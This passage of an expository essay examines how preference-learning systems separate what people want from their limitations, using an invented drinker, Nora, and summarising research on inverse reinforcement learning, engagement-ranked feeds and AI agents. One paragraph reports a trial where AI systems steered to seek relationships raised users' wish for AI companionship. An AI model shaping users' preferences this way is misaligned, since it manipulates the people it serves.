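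This makes the lack-of-power reading appealing for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A friend who dislikes drinking can keep thinking well of Nora by blaming the craving. Caplan's imagined drinker, who says he was a fool, gets some pity from his listeners, and the studies suggest that many of them would have been inclined to believe him anyway. The hidden-preference reading appeals in the same way to someone who thinks that wine with dinner is one of life's pleasures and that Nora's doctor is a killjoy.

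### What agreement between observers can establish

Suppose all of Nora's friends agree that deep down she wants to stop. Such agreement is good evidence in the case of the woman with the toys, because the observers can all see the obstacle and anyone can check their conclusion. If a lid is stuck, someone can open the box and see whether she then hands over the toy. Adults who agree about such a case are using a method that works and seems to begin in the first year of life.

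Nora's friends may agree that she wants to stop drinking because they have noticed the same things, such as the phone calls to the clinic and the week when her craving was mild and she was pleased not to drink. Or it may be because none of them approves of drinking every night. To find out which, the doctor could ask someone who has the same information but different values, such as a cousin who sells wine. If the cousin also thinks that Nora wants to stop, disapproval is probably not the only reason her friends think so.

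A friend of Nora's can also run a version of the Jim experiment alone, by imagining that Nora comes from a strict religious family that considers music sinful, and that she agrees with them. In this version, she has told everyone she wants to give up the piano, but she plays most evenings, enjoys it, regrets it in the morning, and has asked her doctor for something to take away the urge. If the friend thinks Nora is being her real self when she plays but not when she drinks, the friend should be able to point to some difference between the two cases other than a higher opinion of music. The friend may be right that Nora would be better off sober, but if there is no other difference, the doctor should not record that opinion as what Nora wants.

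## Programs that infer preferences and limitations together

A friend who loves music and dislikes wine may judge Nora's piano playing and her drinking by different standards. A program built on an explicit model applies one rule to both, and anyone can read the rule and object to it. Its designers still have to assume something about what counts as a value or an error, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to programs as well as people. But the designers needn't decide beforehand which errors Nora makes, because they can describe several kinds of false belief and weakness and have the program weigh these against her possible values as explanations of her actions.

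The usual method is Bayesian inference. The program starts with many possible versions of Nora, each with a different combination of values, beliefs and weaknesses, and gives each a starting probability. It then calculates how likely each version would be to do what the real Nora did, and raises the probability of the likelier ones while lowering the rest. The result is a probability for each explanation, perhaps 60 per cent that Nora wants to stop but is easily tempted and 40 per cent that she prefers wine.

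### Random slips and unseen reasons

Early programs of this kind allowed for only one weakness, which was random error. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, estimated what an agent values and how randomly it chooses, both at once. They linked the two by the softmax rule, another name for Boltzmann rationality. The chance of choosing an action *a* is proportional to

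*e*<sup>*α*EU(*a*)</sup>,

where EU(*a*) is the expected utility of the action, meaning all the value the agent can expect to follow from it, and *α* sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With *α* = 1, this gives the 73 per cent of evenings on which Nora drank in Models A and B. With *α* = 0 she would drink on half of all evenings, and with *α* = 3 on 95 per cent.

The program worked out behaviour that served the simulated agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour had, because the program could leave out the agent's mistakes. It separates what the agent wants from what it is able to do by assuming that errors have no pattern. If Nora drinks whenever a bottle is open, that is a pattern, so the program counts it as a preference.

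Even patternless behaviour can be interpreted in two ways, as mistakes or as the effect of hidden values. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians derive the softmax rule by assuming that people never make mistakes. In this model, each option has a value that the observer can model, plus an extra value that varies from day to day and that only the person can see. If the extra values follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

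Suppose Nora drinks wine on 73 per cent of evenings. If the other 27 per cent are mistakes, she prefers wine, and a helpful program would make sure she always has some. If she skipped wine on those evenings because she had a headache or an early meeting, the same program would override her good reasons. Rawat and Rust also describe a derivation by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which the rule arises because learning about the options takes effort. The same percentages can therefore reflect error, an unseen preference or limited attention.

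### The donut shop and the vegetarian cafe

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman added false beliefs and time inconsistency, two weaknesses that follow a pattern. They had in mind people who, for example, smoke every day but wish to quit and regret each cigarette. A program could predict such a person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

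They modeled time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, as in the gym example. A reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, and a larger *k* makes the value fall more steeply. The agent can be naive and expect to keep to its first plan, or sophisticated and plan around its own change of mind.

Evans and colleagues illustrated the difference on a small map with two identical donut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route. The route passes the second donut shop, where she stops and eats. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, walks to the cafe by a longer route that avoids that shop.

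In the model, each place has one value on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting and then disappointing. Suppose a donut gives 10 at once and −9 afterwards, for a total of 1, while the cafe gives 4 and then another 4, for a total of 8. With *k* = 1 and no cost for walking, the options look like this:

| Option | Value from the starting point | Value from the door of the second donut shop |
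|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop, 3 steps away | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | |
| Second donut shop, 4 steps away | 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.50 | 10 − 9/2 = 5.50 |
| Cafe by the short route, 6 steps away | 4/7 + 4/8 = 1.07 | 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33 |
| Cafe by the long route, 8 steps away | 4/9 + 4/10 = 0.84 | |

At the start, Alice prefers the short route to the cafe and expects to follow it to the end. Four steps later, the donut is worth 5.50 to her and the cafe 2.33, so she goes into the donut shop. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so for her the short route leads to a donut worth 0.50. The nearer donut shop is worth 0.70 and the long route 0.84, so she takes the long route.

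Alice's path is odd whether she prefers the donut or the cafe. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have bought the same one at the nearer shop, and if she had wanted the cafe and kept to her plan, she would have got there. The program infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive.

If she is naive, her path also shows roughly how much she values the cafe. In the example, if the cafe's value comes in two equal parts, the total must be between about 5 and 19. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second donut shop. Evans and colleagues' program likewise inferred that a naive agent on this path values the cafe more than the donut shop, but not too much more.

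False beliefs can also explain a person's actions. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed and she may not know it. She could have been avoiding the donuts, or she could have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. If she was confident that the shop was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route, but if she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes them. The program therefore can't estimate what she wanted without also estimating what she believed.

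### Why two donuts can count for less than one detour

In a third example, one agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. From these three outings, the program computed a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the agent preferred the cafe.

This is because the agent took Beth's long route on its one visit to the cafe. Someone who prefers the cafe but is easily tempted will often end up with a donut, so the two donuts are only weak evidence against that explanation. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason to avoid a donut shop and would take the long route only by random mistake.

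Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tempted cafe-lover has a 60 per cent chance of ending up with a donut on each outing of the first kind and a 30 per cent chance of making the detour on the other. For a donut-lover, the chances are 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The probability of the whole record is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108 for the cafe-lover and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the donut-lover. If the two were equally likely at the start, the chance that the agent prefers the cafe rises to 57 per cent.

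If slips are rarer, with the donut-lover's chances at 95 per cent and 5 per cent, the figure rises to 71 per cent. Evans and colleagues' figure also rose above 0.59 when they assumed at the outset that very random behaviour was less likely. A version of the program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. It had to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of the agent's next actions were vaguer.

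For Nora, this means that one evening when she walks home by a back street to avoid the wine shop could outweigh, as evidence, several evenings when she drinks. The program separates what an agent wants from what the agent is able to do by assuming that the preference is whatever ranks highest once the discount is removed. Caplan could reply that steep discounting is a preference like any other. The program also assumes that the agent places no value on the detour itself. An agent who wanted to be seen walking past the donut shop would behave in the same way, but the program couldn't identify that agent because it isn't among the candidates.

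### How human judges explained the same paths

Evans and colleagues checked their program against human judgment in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had seen it go to the cafe on two earlier outings. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3, giving the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding temptation for Beth's. Wanting variety, enjoying a long walk and simply wanting a donut all received lower ratings.

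The second experiment left out the earlier outings, and the agent might not have known which places existed or were open. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive path and 40 for the sophisticated one. This time they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One person thought the agent hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, and another thought it might prefer the second shop. The program and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each path. The program gave temptation a lower score because temptation produces these paths only when the values fall within a narrow range.

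Together, the two experiments suggest that people explain an action by weakness of will when they already have some idea of what the person wants. Nora has told her friends that she wants to stop. If they believe her, her statement gives them that idea, as the two earlier trips to the cafe did for the participants.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the record of two donut visits and one cafe visit, and 54 per cent said the agent preferred the cafe. That is close to the program's 59 per cent, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. The result is better evidence against the simpler idea that people just count choices, because then nearly everyone should have said the agent preferred donuts.

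The names of the shops may also have influenced the judges. Newman and colleagues found that people tend to attribute whatever they approve of to a person's true self, and many people approve of vegetarian food more than of donuts. If the signs were swapped and the agent took a long detour around a vegetarian cafe to reach a donut, the program would reach the same conclusion, but human judges might not. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgment.

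### Options that were never available

A program can have the right model of a person's beliefs and patience and still be wrong about what they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

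Suppose Nora's assistant program is estimating whether she would prefer alcohol-free wine to ordinary wine. It starts by giving equal chances to her preferring the alcohol-free kind by 1 and her preferring the ordinary kind by 1, and it uses the softmax rule with *α* = 1. After ten orders of ordinary wine, it puts the chance that she prefers the alcohol-free kind at about 1 in 22,000. But if the shop has never stocked alcohol-free wine, her orders are no evidence about this preference, so the chance should still be 1 in 2, and each further order moves the program's estimate further from that.

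Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route open to them across a map with patches of lava, while a robot inferred their values using a partly wrong list of those routes. They sorted the mistakes into five classes, according to how the robot's list overlapped with the true one and whether the best route on the robot's list was really open to the person. In every class, the typical mistake did no harm because the robot's plan was still equally good, but the average loss differed widely between classes. In the worst class, the robot scored 2.06 less on average than it would have with the right list, a loss about equal to the 2 it received for reaching the goal. The largest single loss was 24.7.

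In the worst class of error, the robot's list of possible routes includes good ones that the person couldn't take and leaves out bad ones that the person rejected. In one case, the person had two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long walks and lava, when in fact the person disliked both.

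Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of listing more options. A longer list is likely to include something worse than what the person chose, which keeps the robot from getting the person's preference backwards. But this only works if the person had at least two options. If Nora can't abstain on a bad evening, drinking is her only option, and a program that also lists abstaining will still get her preference backwards. The advice may suit route-planning robots, but in Nora's case it favours the hidden-preference reading.

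The program separates what Nora wants from what she can do by assuming a list of her options. It treats the options she doesn't choose as unwanted and anything missing from the list as impossible. It can't infer the list from her choices, but it can sometimes ask her about it, as Freedman and colleagues propose. "Did you see the alcohol-free wine?" is easier to answer than "What do you really want?", and Nora has less reason to distort her answer. "Could you have left the bottle alone last night?" is much harder, for the reasons Watson gave.

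### Learning a person's weaknesses from examples

Evans and colleagues had to choose which weaknesses to include, whereas Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from behaviour. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

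Shah and colleagues used a neural network to represent the person's planner. To make the problem solvable, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tested two versions of the program, each with a further assumption. The first version learned how the person planned from 7,000 tasks in which the person's values were given, then used this to infer the person's values in 1,000 more. For the second version, which was given no values, they assumed that the person was close to error-free. This version started with a planner trained on simulated error-free behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the values together.

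They tested both on 12 simulated people, six with random slips and six without. In each group, one person made no systematic errors, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, naively time-inconsistent, or time-inconsistent in the sophisticated way. They measured the share of the possible reward that someone would collect by acting on the inferred values.

| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
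|---|---|
| Assume the person makes no errors | 67.0% |
| Assume the person makes only random slips | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known values | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and values together, starting from an error-free planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and values together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning a person's weaknesses worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. For a person who made no errors, an exact calculation with the correct assumption recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 per cent. For a person who made random slips, however, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7 per cent.

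The last row of the table shows that a method can predict a person's moves well without learning what the person wants. On new maps, the method without the error-free start predicted 72.4 per cent of the error-free person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the same method with the start. It was the best predictor of all those tested but learned almost nothing about the person's preferences. The impossibility theorem allows for this result. Even if Nora's assistant program forecasts her wine orders perfectly, that accuracy is no reason to trust its inferences about what she wants.

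A program for Nora could start with tasks in which her aim is clear, such as catching trains and paying bills. It could learn from these how she plans and what tends to go wrong, and then apply this to her evenings. To separate what she wants from what she is able to do, the program would have to assume that she has the same weaknesses everywhere. Shah and colleagues call that assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If Nora has never missed a train, for example, the program would take her for a reliable planner and conclude that she drinks because she wants to.

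### When a known weakness helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person's weakness can reveal their values to an observer who knows what the weakness is. They simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned far enough ahead all merged smoothly between two other cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake and ran off the road, while those who cared less merged like everyone else. An observer who knew that the drivers were short-sighted learned about as much from one manoeuvre as from the answer to a yes-or-no question.

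Alice's stop at the donut shop was informative in the same way. If she had walked past it to the cafe, the observer would have known only that she valued the cafe enough to resist the donuts. Because she gave in, the observer also had an upper limit on how much she valued the cafe. Nora's lapses could provide similar limits. If she drinks when a bottle is open on the table but never goes out to buy one, her wish to stop is stronger than a craving at a distance and weaker than one at close range.

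But the observer has to know that the behaviour is a craving. Chan and colleagues also tested programs that treated people with systematic biases as if they made only random slips. Some did worse than programs that kept their initial guess without using the behaviour at all. Assuming the right kind of bias often improved the results greatly, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Programs that modelled a short-sighted person as short-sighted, but with the wrong formula, also did better than those that assumed random slips. So a program that separates what people want from what they are able to do can use approximate numbers, as long as it assumes roughly the right kind of weakness.

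These results come from simulated people because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can check a program's answer only if they know what the person really values. With a real person, they would have to infer those values from behaviour or reports. If their theory of the person's biases were wrong, they would get the wrong values and never find out. Shah and colleagues' tests also use simulated people. Both sets of tests show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether those assumptions hold for Nora.

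Some designers hope to limit the damage by keeping a program uncertain about what people want. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) supports this as a way to avoid drawing conclusions from too few examples, but warns that it doesn't help with systematic bias. Someone with an addiction may want to be rid of it but still, in the moment, reward whatever feeds it. A program that is built to assume all mistakes are random will become more certain with each example, as Nora's program did about the alcohol-free wine.

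### Later methods: comparing people and fixing one unknown

More recent work looks for cases where some of the unknowns can be determined, for example by comparing people who want the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but look different distances into the future. In an intensive care unit, for instance, doctors may all want to take patients off the ventilator safely but give different weight to how long it takes. According to Rawat and Rust, watching such experts can reveal both the shared reward and how heavily each person discounts the future.

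This approach assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so any differences in their behaviour must come from differences in planning. That is reasonable for doctors with the same patients. But if a program compared Nora with her neighbour, who rarely drinks, it would infer that the neighbour is more patient, though he may just dislike wine.

Another approach is to study cases where the goal is obvious. Professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, so a researcher can set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. With the reward fixed, Anderson and colleagues (2025) used players' choices of where to serve to estimate their beliefs about their chances. Economists more often fix the beliefs instead. They assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and attribute whatever remains unexplained to preferences. If Nora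 wrongly thinks that two glasses with food can't hurt her, this method treats her as someone who knows the risk and accepts it.

A third approach fixes the value of one option in each situation. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of stories published in instalments and set the value of giving up on a story at zero, which let them estimate what each instalment was worth to readers. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

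In Nora's case, a program might assign a value of 0 to an evening without wine. If her choices show that drinking is worth 1 more to her than abstaining, it will value drinking at 1, which implies that she enjoys it. But suppose an evening spent fighting the craving is really worth −2 to her. Drinking is then worth −1, and she makes the same choices because abstaining is worse. If the doctor offers a treatment that would make a sober evening worth 0, Nora would be better off with her wine according to the first set of values, but better off with the treatment according to the second.

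### People who are still learning what they like

All the methods so far assume that the person's way of choosing is settled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2026 work on people who are still finding out what they like. Nora would be such a person in her second week without wine. She hasn't spent a sober evening at home for years, and she tries swimming, films and cards. A program that assumed she already knew how she likes to spend sober evenings would infer from several dull ones that she dislikes being sober in the evening.

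What the program can learn depends on how she learns. If it assumes only that her average loss from poor choices fades over time, it can find her favourite activity but can't rank the rest. That ranking matters when her favourite is unavailable, such as when the swimming pool is closed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no program can do better in general. Their proof uses a learner who always chooses the same option. She would behave this way whether that option were the only good one or all the options were equally good, so any program must be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases.

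If she chooses by the softmax rule and her estimates of the options approach the truth, she will still watch a film or play cards from time to time, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. If she ends up swimming on 70 per cent of evenings, watching films on 20 per cent and playing cards on 10 per cent, then with *α* = 1 swimming is better than films by log(70/20) = 1.25, and films are better than cards by log(20/10) = 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, after she has tried every option at least once, the average error of this method shrinks towards zero as the program sees more choices. The program has to know *α*, because if *α* were 2, the same percentages would mean differences half as large.

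They leave open whether some program can also learn to predict such a person's choices about as efficiently as they conjecture. They also concede that the softmax rule describes human limits poorly, since a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

Both versions use change over time to distinguish preferences from limitations. They attribute mistakes that fade to inexperience and treat lasting habits as preferences, apart from occasional random slips. If Nora's craving for wine weakens over a few months, the program will wrongly attribute her early relapses to inexperience, but it will be right not to count them as her preference. If the craving never weakens, the program will infer that she likes wine.

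## Evidence from systems that learn from what users do and say

If Nora's assistant program infers that she likes wine, it adds another bottle to her weekly order. When she drinks it, the program counts this as further evidence that she likes wine. Social media companies have run similar systems for years. Their programs predict which posts and videos each user will click on, reply to or linger over, and show those first. In effect, these systems treat whatever holds a user's attention as what the user wants.

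### How longer sessions can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company that learns from its users' behavior to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The company in their model only wants its users to be happy, so any harm comes from misreading them.

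The user in the model has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the impulsive part wants another with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user carries on automatically; otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. While the reflective part is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

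A session therefore has two stages. In the first, the reflective part is still interested, and each item is worth *v* − *W* on average. In the second, it has had enough but the impulsive part keeps going, and each item costs *W*. The average number of items in a session, *T*, and the average value of the session to the user, *S*, are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

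The reflective part also decides whether to open the app. If *S* would be negative, it doesn't, and the session length is zero.

Suppose Ines and Omar both use a video app, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. For Ines, *q* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.5, so she watches four videos she wants and one she doesn't. Her session is worth 4 × 2 − 1 = 7. For Omar, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.75, so he watches two videos he wants and three he doesn't, and his session is worth 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. The company sees each of them watch five videos. Recording more sessions won't help the company tell them apart, because swapping *p* and *q* in this model doesn't change how often each session length occurs.

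The company may now look for videos that keep Omar watching. If it can raise *p* without changing anything else, this is what happens:

| Chance that the impulsive part wants another video | Average session | Average value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 videos | 4 |
| 50% | 3 videos | 3 |
| 75% | 5 videos | 1 |
| 80% | 6 videos | 0 |
| 85% | Omar stops opening the app | 0 |

A company that measures session length would see every increase up to 80 per cent as an improvement. Beyond that, Omar quits "cold turkey". He watches longest at 80 per cent, where the app is worth nothing to him.

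Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad for the user. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved, as when a long series of instructional videos holds someone who would have been better off with one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold the reflective part's interest for longer while giving less value per item. If nothing on the app is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement works almost as well as maximising value.

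They also suggest ways to find out which kind of content an app has. One is to ask users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. In the example, a session of ten videos leaves Ines better off by 14.5 on average and Omar worse off by 1.5. Another is to insert a break, which gives users who were watching on impulse a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. This works like the experiments that remove an obstacle, and it likewise depends on the designer being right about what the break does.

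The model doesn't test the lack-of-power reading, because it treats the reflective part's preferences as the user's actual ones. *S* leaves out what the impulsive part gets from the videos, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Someone who sides with Caplan could also point out that Omar is better off with the app than without it, since his reflective part would otherwise not open it. A ban would therefore hurt him, even though he would benefit from shorter sessions. But if he underestimated how long he was going to stay, he might keep opening an app that made him worse off.

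### What Twitter showed its users and what they asked for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter, now called X, gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

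The second set of tweets is important because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people may want an angry feed, so an angry feed is not by itself evidence that the ranking exploits an impulse.

Participants liked the tweets selected by the ranking slightly better than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranking selected tweets whose authors expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. It also selected tweets that were more hostile towards the other political side, and participants felt worse about their opponents after reading its choices. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with recent tweets in order. People's use of the site therefore conflicted with their stated wishes for political tweets,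 but there was little conflict for tweets in general.

Milli and colleagues then simulated feeds based on people's answers. From the 20 or so tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based ones. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other political side. They also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement-based feeds.

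Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did, which suggests that their considered wishes were more tolerant than their impulses. Milli and colleagues, however, suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Their result is also weak evidence that participants were candid, since someone who only wanted to sound fair-minded might have asked for more from the other side.

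When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. That version may be better for society, but the preference for civility came from the researchers. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement-based ranking had picked roughly half of them. With a larger pool, people might have found civil tweets from their opponents that they were glad to read.

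### Whether the gap in people's feeds is a conflict

Some of the difference between what people say and what they click on arises because they list only some of their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined 698 users of a news recommender who had listed their interests. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked on most was on their list, compared with 62 per cent when the researchers shuffled the lists among users. But the lists overlapped much less with the full range of what people read. If someone who lists politics and sport also reads about a flood in a nearby town, there is no need to decide which of these interests is the real one.

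Other users do describe a conflict. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. They may be right, but this explanation also spares them from blaming themselves. The study excluded people who showed no gap, so it can't show how common such conflicts are.

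Each participant also made a feed for an imaginary person. These feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. Asking people to choose for someone else gives them less reason to make themselves look good, but it also removes the temptation, because they won't be using the feed themselves.

For a larger experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommendation systems that followed either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and tested them on 6,488 people. Recommendations that followed ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to think their time had been well spent. If they had only been professing their ideals, we might have expected these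 recommendations to bore them. A sceptic can reply that people reported these benefits themselves, and that they clicked more when recommendations followed their actual preferences.

### Instructing an AI agent by words or by choices

Unlike a feed's users, Nora can tell her assistant program what she wants, or let it use her past orders. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two ways of instructing an AI agent. The 267 participants first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs.

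For each participant, one Claude Opus 4.5 agent was given only the earlier choices and another was given only the written instructions. The agent with the choices predicted 74 per cent of the participant's new choices, the agent with the instructions predicted 71 per cent, and an agent given no information about the participant predicted 65 per cent. Two past choices could be as useful as the instructions, as long as they came from the harder problems or from those designed to catch departures from standard economic theory.

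The main difficulty seems to have been putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's earlier choices, an agent that read them predicted 73 per cent of the participant's new choices. Instructions worked worst for people whose choices broke the standard rules, a pattern that can be easy to show through choices but hard to describe. For example, such a person might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller.

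People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked that agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

These results don't show that Nora's assistant program should trust her wine orders over her words, because the experiment scored agents on how well they predicted people's later choices. That standard is sensible for lotteries, since few people regularly regret their taste in them, but an agent that ignored Nora's instruction to stop buying wine would also score very well by it. Ellis and Huang leave for future research cases where words and choices may truly diverge, for example because people give too much weight to the present or say what others approve of. They note that the person's true preference may be unclear in such cases,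 which makes it hard to say which agent did better.

Agents already have to act when a person's choices and instructions conflict. The researchers also gave agents both kinds of information and looked at the problems where they pointed to different answers. Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how the companies train their models. If the same difference holds for groceries, what Nora's assistant program does about her wine could depend on which company's model it uses.

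### Using what people say without taking it literally

The economics paper *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's statements to sort them into types, which makes the statements informative even when they are poor forecasts. Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90 per cent chance of accepting a job whatever it pays, and another reports 90 per cent if the pay is high and 10 per cent if it is low. Both may be exaggerating, but the second cares more about pay.

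This invented example applies the method to a drug that reduces craving. Before anyone decides whether to take it, a doctor asks a group of drinkers how likely they would be to avoid alcohol on a given evening with the drug and without it. Half give the first answer in the table and half give the second.

| What people say beforehand | Dry evenings with the drug | Dry evenings without it |
|---|---|---|
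| 90% likely to stay dry either way | 80% | 70% |
| 90% likely with the drug, 10% without | 50% | 20% |

Suppose half of the drinkers take the drug, and four-fifths of those who take it gave the second answer. Takers then stay dry on 56 per cent of evenings and the others on 60 per cent, so the drug looks slightly harmful, but only because the people who struggle most take it. When we compare people who gave the same answer, the drug adds 10 percentage points in one group and 30 in the other, or 20 on average. Their answers, taken literally, would have implied an average of 40.

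The method works if the answers capture whatever makes some people more likely both to take the drug and to drink, even if people's forecasts are wrong. If one survey records what people say and another records what different people do, the method gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

Méango and colleagues compared older Americans' forecasts about working with what they later did. In 2016 a survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was bad, and in 2018 it recorded what had happened. According to the forecasts, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from people's actual choices was smaller, and combining the two sources gave a similar result to using the choices alone.

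Nora's doctor could use this method to estimate how much less people who answer as Nora does would drink with the drug, but not whether they would be glad to drink less. The method predicts what people do when their circumstances change, and its predictions are consistent with both the hidden-preference reading and the lack-of-power reading.

### The argument for a different target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy a person's preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and these preferences vary with context and change over time. If ten years of drinking have changed what Nora wants, a program may not be able to choose between her earlier and later preferences by working out what she would want if she were better informed, because the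 later ones may be no better or worse informed than the earlier ones. Preferences can also adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings.

A program that serves someone's current preferences may have helped to produce them. In a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked to AI systems that the researchers had adjusted either to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. The relationship-seeking systems raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 percentage points. If a company treated that intention as a reason to offer more companionship, it would be responding partly to its own influence.

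Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, and that society should work out those standards. A good assistant doesn't pretend to be certain of what someone wants or assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. It helps people make hard choices without choosing for them. It can put a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do part of this, since people who rate a chatbot's answers during its training usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless rather than what they would personally like.

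They still accept learning from preferences in narrow tasks where people know how to weigh one consideration against another, such as buying groceries. But Nora's wine is on a grocery order, so even a narrow task can contain the kind of conflict that makes preferences a poor guide.

The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle her case either. At eight o'clock she asks for a bottle. Respect for her autonomy suggests ordering it, while respect for her values suggests reminding her that she wanted to stop, or refusing. The right choice depends on whether she values stopping or only says so for the doctor's benefit. The proposal is more useful as a guide to what the program may do while it is unsure. It can ask her or let her set a rule for herself, but it may not decide for her based on a guess.

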